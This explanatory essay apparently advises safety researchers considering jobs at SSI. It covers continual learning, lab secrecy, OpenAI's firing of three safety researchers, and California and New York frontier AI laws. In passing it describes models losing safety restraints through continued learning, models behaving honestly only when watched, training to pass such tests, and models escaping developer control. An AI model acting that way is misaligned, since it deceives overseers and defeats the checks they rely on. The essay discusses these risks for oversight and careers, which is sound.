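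The last objection concerns continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after release, which is central to the superintelligence Sutskever describes. In today's models, the weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) stay fixed once training ends. As Globes explains, a model holds a new document in a temporary window that disappears with the conversation. A continual learner would change its weights as it worked, and because its safety training is stored in those same weights, new lessons could overwrite that training. Globes mentions earlier attempts in which models lost information or safety restraints in this way. Even without such a loss, after six months of work in a hospital the model would no longer be the system that was tested before release. And if copies pooled their learning, as Patel imagined, a bad lesson taught to one could reach them all.

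In August 2026, Globes reported estimates that SSI had solved this problem. The article didn't say whose estimates they were, and added that it was not at all certain that SSI had built a safer model. *Ilya新模型要来了？投资人爆料*, from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), reported a rumor passed on by the AI commentator Andrew Curran that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Curran called the rumor unverified, and neither report is much help to an applicant.

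People keep learning all their lives and still care what others think of them, which Sutskever noted is true even of most people with serious mental or emotional problems. If SSI could make a model's values that durable, learning on the job would not have to weaken them. Until it can, a model that keeps learning would need testing for as long as it was in use, and SSI would need a way to restore an earlier version when something went wrong. Researchers who design tests for dangerous behavior would therefore have more to do at SSI than at a lab whose models stay fixed.

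## What secrecy does for and against a safety researcher

An AI lab can keep secret how it builds its systems, what it learns about their safety, who works there and how it makes decisions. SSI discloses very little about any of these, but it has better reasons to hide some than others. For example, a rival could use SSI's training method to build a more powerful model, but knowing who sits on SSI's board wouldn't help it do that.

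### What SSI keeps to itself

SSI has given only hints about its methods. Israel Hayom (2025), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that Sutskever had told associates he wasn't using OpenAI's methods and had found a "different mountain to climb", with early signs of promise. James Cham, a partner at Bloomberg Beta, a venture firm that had not invested in SSI, said everyone was curious about the insight and called the bet "super-high risk".

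Nvidia saw more of SSI's research before it invested, though the companies' joint announcement describes it as "closely guarded". So SSI can show its work to an outsider when it has a reason to, presumably under a confidentiality agreement. It could let an independent safety group review the work on the same terms, but the companies mentioned no such review.

SSI has so far published no safety findings. FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026) reports that Sutskever has left open the possibility of publishing some work on superintelligence safety while keeping SSI's main research private. That would suit safety researchers well.

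In March 2025, according to Israel Hayom, SSI also discouraged its roughly 20 employees from mentioning it on their LinkedIn profiles. A single unnamed person said that anyone who came to the office for a job interview first had to leave their phone in a Faraday cage, a container that shuts out radio signals. By July 2026 a reporter could find 33 people on LinkedIn with links to SSI, so the company has either relaxed its practice on LinkedIn profiles or never enforced it strictly.

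Outsiders know least about how SSI makes decisions. Its home page doesn't name any board members or mention a safety committee, a safety framework like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, voluntary safety commitments or the terms of the company's employment contracts. SSI may still have all of these, because companies don't normally put them on a home page of about two hundred words.

Sutskever would probably decide whether an alarming result should stop a training run, and SSI hasn't said who could overrule him. He knows from the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI in 2023 that a board's formal powers can have little effect. An applicant could reasonably ask how that experience affected the way he set up SSI.

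### The case for secrecy

Secrecy about methods makes most sense if Sutskever is right that poor generalization causes both misalignment and slow learning. A paper on how to fix one might then also show how to fix the other, and any competitor could use it to build a stronger system while ignoring safety. A researcher who worries about this may be relieved to work somewhere that doesn't expect them to publish.

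But many safety findings don't carry that risk. Suppose someone at SSI developed a test that catches models which behave honestly only when they think someone is checking. SSI could publish it, and other labs could run it on their own models without learning how SSI trains anything. The drawback is that developers could train a model to pass the test, but publishing it would do little to make anyone's AI more capable.

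Theft is a more ordinary worry. While a researcher at OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about protecting model weights and "algorithmic secrets" from spies, especially Chinese ones. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and human resources officially warned him for doing so. Someone who shares his fears might find SSI's Faraday cage reassuring. A small company with few visitors has fewer ways to lose a secret, though employees can still remember ideas and take them to their next job.

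SSI might hide its staff list partly to make poaching harder. In 2025 Meta hired AI experts away from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple and SSI, probably for several million each, according to heise online's *Meta on a shopping spree*. A recruiter can't easily call people whose employer is unknown. Secrecy protects the company more than the researcher, who gets fewer offers and has less to bargain with.

A final benefit of secrecy is that researchers who don't have to publish can spend a year on a question that may lead nowhere, without splitting a long project into papers to meet conference deadlines. They also avoid disputes with management over what they may say in public, which have led several people to leave OpenAI.

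### What stays unpublished

After OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, the company brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR released a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). That openness let safety staff at every other lab check their own test environments for similar weaknesses.

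If SSI's systems did something similar inside its own network, its researchers might learn just as much, but nobody else would learn anything unless SSI told them. How much this matters depends on who builds superintelligence first. A published safety result can help whichever lab gets there, but a secret one helps only if SSI's own system turns out to be important. If SSI had a one in ten chance of being first (an invented figure), its unpublished alignment work would do little for the system that mattered in the other nine cases. SSI could still share its findings later, when it judged the danger close enough, but it has not publicly promised to, as OpenAI did when it set up Superalignment.

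Some safety problems also need several companies to act together. Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the fall of 2026, did what ABC News describes as "cross-company work" on keeping advanced models monitorable, so that people can still follow what a model is doing and why. A lab that gives up readable reasoning for a more powerful design puts pressure on the others to follow. SSI is working on a new kind of learner, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone could monitor it. A researcher interested in this problem could work on it inside SSI but would probably have trouble joining the wider effort.

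Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. SSI has around 50 people, so only a handful can know enough about any one safety question to find the flaw in a colleague's argument, and they all work for the same boss. Academic peer review is slow and often poor, but it brings in readers who have no stake in the result. Nvidia would not be such a reader, since it invested in SSI and sells it chips.

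Secrecy can also hurt a researcher's career. After three years at SSI, a researcher may have only the company's name and the good opinion of former colleagues to show for it, whereas someone leaving a frontier lab can usually point to papers or safety reports. This matters more to someone a year out of graduate school than to a well-known scientist, because people normally make their reputations in those early years. SSI is said to care more about ability than credentials, but the next employer may not.

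Researchers can't count on publishing freely at frontier labs, either. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he said the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024). Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, made a similar complaint when he left later. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that he described in his farewell message a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI.

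Selective publishing can mislead readers in a way that silence doesn't, because they see only the results that suit the company. Still, OpenAI's staff have published a good deal of safety work under these limits, while SSI's staff have published none.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the fall of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on October 1, saying the three had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals that day. A spokesperson said the three had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" and gone outside established procedures (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*).

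A week later the researchers posted an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, denying that they had mishandled anything. Their individual accounts differ quite a lot:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was the way he had communicated with METR about the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its policies while the investigation went on.
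- Balesni's work on monitorability had the support of board members and executives, the letter said. He checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang said OpenAI fired her for getting into an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she wrote, and had not acted on her request to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

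The three also denied leaking information to the press about less monitorable designs in OpenAI's newest models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Balesni went further than the letter, writing on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. All three had posted on X in September, either calling on labs to pace frontier model development or raising safety concerns.

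OpenAI rejects that explanation. It said an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an evaluation group, and that the decision had nothing to do with speaking out. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had violated.

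No outside party has checked either account. The researchers have given far more detail, but all of it is their own version of events. The September posts make retaliation plausible but don't prove it, since a company can have a real complaint about people who also criticize it. Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said he was fired for sharing a safety document with outside researchers.

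OpenAI's silence about the details does harm even if its complaint is fair. Safety staff who need to talk to METR can't tell what Korbak did wrong, so the cautious ones will talk less. Wang told her former colleagues that "you could be next, without being told why".

SSI's staff may have a clearer rule, if that rule is to tell outsiders nothing. They are also less likely to end up in Korbak's position, because SSI has announced no work with outside evaluators. But a researcher who fell out with SSI over safety would start with fewer advantages than the three at OpenAI had. Their dispute became public within about a week. Reporters already followed OpenAI closely, METR's report was public, and there were named committees to send the letter to. A former SSI employee could still post on X, but readers might have no earlier work to judge that person by and no independent account of the research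 in question.

Confidentiality agreements would make it harder still. In 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that such agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the group offered few details, which is to be expected from people who had signed confidentiality agreements.

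### Whether the law covers SSI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are the two state laws most likely to matter here. Under both, coverage depends first on computing power. SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

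SSI has no products, so it almost certainly doesn't earn the more than $500 million a year that would make it a large developer under California's SB 53. Affiliates' revenue also counts toward that threshold, and Nvidia, which has invested in SSI, earns vastly more. But the law, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines an affiliate as a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. Neither Nvidia nor SSI has described the investment as giving Nvidia control.

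It is not publicly known whether SSI has passed the computing threshold, but it could afford to. Assuming a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. But SSI is looking for a system that learns from far fewer examples than today's models. If it succeeds, it might build something very powerful while staying under the threshold.

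| Main duties under SB 53 | Who has them | Would they bind SSI? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | No, while it has no revenue |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for models used internally | Large developers | No, while it has no revenue |
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a model | All frontier developers | Only at a release, and only above the computing threshold |
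| Respect whistleblower protections | All frontier developers | Yes, if it has passed the computing threshold |

The second row fits SSI worst. PolicyRisk notes that large developers normally have to send these summaries every three months. The summaries are the part of the law best suited to a lab that builds powerful systems without releasing them, but the revenue test exempts a lab that has no products to sell.

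The original version of New York's frontier AI law was better suited to covering SSI. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it applied to developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. A lab with billions from investors could have met that test without any revenue. The legislature then replaced it with California's revenue test.

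The RAISE Act probably doesn't apply to SSI. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the Act covers companies that make their models available in New York, and SSI hasn't made one available anywhere.

For SSI's staff, the most useful part of either law is probably California's whistleblower protection, which applies regardless of a developer's revenue. It covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The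 definition includes harm from a model evading its developer's control, and it covers developing a model as well as releasing it.

If a safety researcher in Palo Alto found that an unreleased model could escape its controls, and managers ignored the finding, the researcher would be protected for reporting it to the attorney general but would not get the same protection for going to a journalist or to METR. At a company where everyone works on safety and capabilities together, it may also be unclear whose job includes managing these risks.

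If SSI is still below the computing threshold, its California staff would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report suspected violations of the law. Training a dangerous model may not break any law. Staff in Tel Aviv may not have either protection and should get advice on Israeli law.

Anyone with an offer from SSI should read the confidentiality and exit terms before accepting. The most important clause to look for is one that lets the company take back shares from people who criticize it, as OpenAI's agreements once did. It is also worth asking for written permission to discuss safety problems with at least one named outside body.
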